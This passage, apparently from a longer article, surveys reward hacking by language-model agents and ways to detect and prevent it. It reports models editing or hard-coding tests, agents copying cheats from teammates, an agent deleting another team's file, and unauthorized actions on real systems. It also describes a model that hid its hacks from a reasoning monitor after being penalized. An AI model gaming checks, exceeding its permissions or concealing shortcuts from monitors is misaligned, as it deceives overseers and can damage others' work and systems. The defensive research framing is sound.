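Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating can also spread between programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then with reinforcement learning on their number puzzles. Among its HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that passed by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model couldn't edit the tests there and instead copied expected answers from the visible tests into its code, so it had apparently learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

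Agents can pick up cheats from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a later problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

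Loops that show agents their past successes could spread a shortcut in the same way. Replaying old answers can protect a policy against forgetting, but it carries a similar risk because some answers stored as correct may have passed the verifier despite being wrong. Removing cheated solutions from the record is safer than marking them as failures.

Cheating in tests can also have consequences outside them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during cybersecurity tests, took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. The company blamed failures in its security procedures and two alignment problems, including a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

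### How often do current models cheat?

Some models cheat much more often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It measures how often each model cheats on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

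*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Reaching a goal in a harmful way counts as cheating, as does tampering with a score. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

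Cybersecurity tests earlier in the year gave rates between these extremes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), five OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, because the detector may miss cases.

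All these figures describe finished models, so they don't show how often a policy will cheat during training. A policy with a low cheating rate will find shortcuts less often at first, but if the verifier rewards those shortcuts, the rate can rise quickly, as it did in Deng and colleagues' runs.

### Using a different score for promotion

An obvious first step is to prevent the model from tampering with the verifier. In *Countdown-Code*, a read-only test file would block one of the two main hacks, and a check against the original puzzle would block the other. Hidden tests also make it harder to pass by memorizing answers, because code that hard-codes the outputs for three visible examples will usually fail on a fourth.

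Even a hidden grader can be unreliable. If its scores determine the reward, the policy can gradually learn what the grader favours. Fixing each loophole as it appears is also getting harder. Deng and colleagues cite reports that new hacks have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them.

A trainer can therefore use one score to train the policy and another to decide on promotions. In the 60% example, the training score is 90%, but a second grader that the shortcut can't fool gives 60%, so the policy stays at its current level. This prevents the false promotion, but the shortcut still earns a reward, so the policy may use it more and more, until the training score approaches 100% while the promotion score stays at 60% or falls.

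Khalifa and colleagues' results show how useful this gap can be as a warning. They trained their models on whether the test file reported a pass, and separately recorded whether the answer solved the original puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Several more did so after training on the example solutions from o4-mini. A cheating model's training score kept rising while its true score levelled off or collapsed. A loop that used only the training score would have counted this as steady progress.

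A program can calculate the true score of a number puzzle with very little compute. For most tasks, a more reliable grader takes more resources, but it doesn't have to check every attempt. In the 60% example, a third of the passing attempts used the shortcut, so if someone inspects ten passing attempts chosen at random, the chance of seeing no cheating is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. If only 1% of passing attempts involve cheating, it takes about 300 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding one.

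Code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a bug, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove cheating. Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model to look for deliberate shortcuts, and its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. A trainer could use a similar monitor to choose which attempts people should read.

The second score also has to come from tasks that aren't used in training, for the same reasons as in any independent evaluation. A model could also score below its ability, so a low score doesn't prove that it can't do the tasks.

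### Suspending an environment when the scores diverge

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that adjusts difficulty and includes several of these protections. The loop trained a model with four billion parameters to design and repair web pages. Because good design has no single correct answer, the reward combined automatic measurements of the page with the opinions of language-model judges. Such a reward gives the model many ways to raise its score without improving the page.

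The researchers tested each proposed measurement before using it in the reward. It had to agree with expert designers on at least 85% of the page pairs where it found a clear difference. It also had to get worse after deliberate damage to a page, recover after a repair, and give consistent results. Finally, they compared pages that experts preferred with pages built specifically to exploit the measurement. For example, using the same gap everywhere on a page improves its score for consistent spacing, even though related items no longer appear closer together. The measurement failed if it favoured the exploit in more than 20% of cases.

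Only seven of the 16 automatic measurements passed, along with six of the ten qualities that the judges could rate. The rejected measurements included alignment and line length. Leaving them out removed some opportunities for cheating but also gave the policy less guidance on page composition.

During training, the model could run a limited check on its work, but it couldn't see the graders that set its reward. The researchers tracked the gap between its scores on the visible and hidden versions of the same measurements, because a growing gap would suggest that it was learning to satisfy only the visible ones. For the kinds of task used in training, the gap reached 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

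The difficulty rule was Xu and colleagues' target-rate method with one addition. Each environment also has a *canary* score, which comes from experts or from a judge that plays no part in the reward. The loop suspends an environment for human review if, over a set number of steps,

- its average reward from the judges has risen, and
- its canary score has stayed flat or fallen.

For instance, if the judges' average score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 while the canary score stays at 0.55, the policy has probably learned to score well with those judges without designing better pages. Suspension stops training from reinforcing the shortcut, which a separate promotion score alone would not do.

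The rule uses only the direction in which each score changes, so noise can trigger it. If neither score is really changing, the judges' score will rise by chance about half the time, and the canary will fall about half the time. If their errors are independent, both will happen in roughly a quarter of checks, suspending the environment. The rule can also miss cheating if the policy improves slightly. A canary that rises from 0.55 to 0.56 prevents suspension even if the judges' score jumps from 0.60 to 0.90. Requiring a minimum gap between the two increases would address both problems, though the trainer would have to choose how large a gap to require.

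Expert canary scores are also expensive. Choubey and colleagues calculate that it takes about 385 comparisons to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often experts agree with a measurement. A separate language-model judge costs less, but it may have the same weaknesses as the judges used in the reward. And if canary scores determine which environments stay in training, the canary is no longer fully independent, so the final evaluation needs another judge.

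The whole system gave encouraging results. On types of task not used in training, experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60% of 400 comparisons. The improvement in reward differed from the improvement according to experts by 0.045, just within the researchers' limit of 0.05. On an outside set of tasks, the difference was 0.06. But the researchers didn't train a version without the suspension rule, so the study doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

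It also found that doing nothing was a simpler way to earn an undeserved reward. In an environment where the task was to adapt a desktop page to smaller screens, a policy could earn 0.48 out of 1 without solving the task, above the intended limit of 0.4, because an untouched page kept its working buttons and other functions. A trainer can check for this before training by scoring the unchanged starting state, and should set any pass mark well above that score.

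### Penalizing the cheating, not the admission

A trainer who can detect a shortcut may want to penalize it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a model passed the test without solving the puzzle. In their environment, a program can detect this by checking whether the model has changed the original files. The penalty brought cheating below 20%, and honest performance continued to improve. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

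Removing the cheated examples before reinforcement learning worked even better. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method tested. Instructions not to alter the tests also suppressed cheating, but honest performance fell to about 40% with one version and zero with a stricter one. Instructions are also unreliable with finished models. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tests by cheating.

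Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning is risky. A model that writes "I'll just make the test return True" is easy to catch, but if training penalizes that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task honestly or by cheating without stating its plan.

Google's safety report for one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

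Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total rose by 26% to 126, about 46 of them silent. Admitted hacks would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so a monitor that counted admissions would show a 10% drop in cheating even though cheating had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs.

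The model's reasoning remains useful for finding loopholes if it doesn't affect the reward. When a monitor finds a shortcut described in the reasoning, the trainer can fix the verifier, recalculate the promotion score without the affected attempts, and return the model to the last level it passed without cheating.
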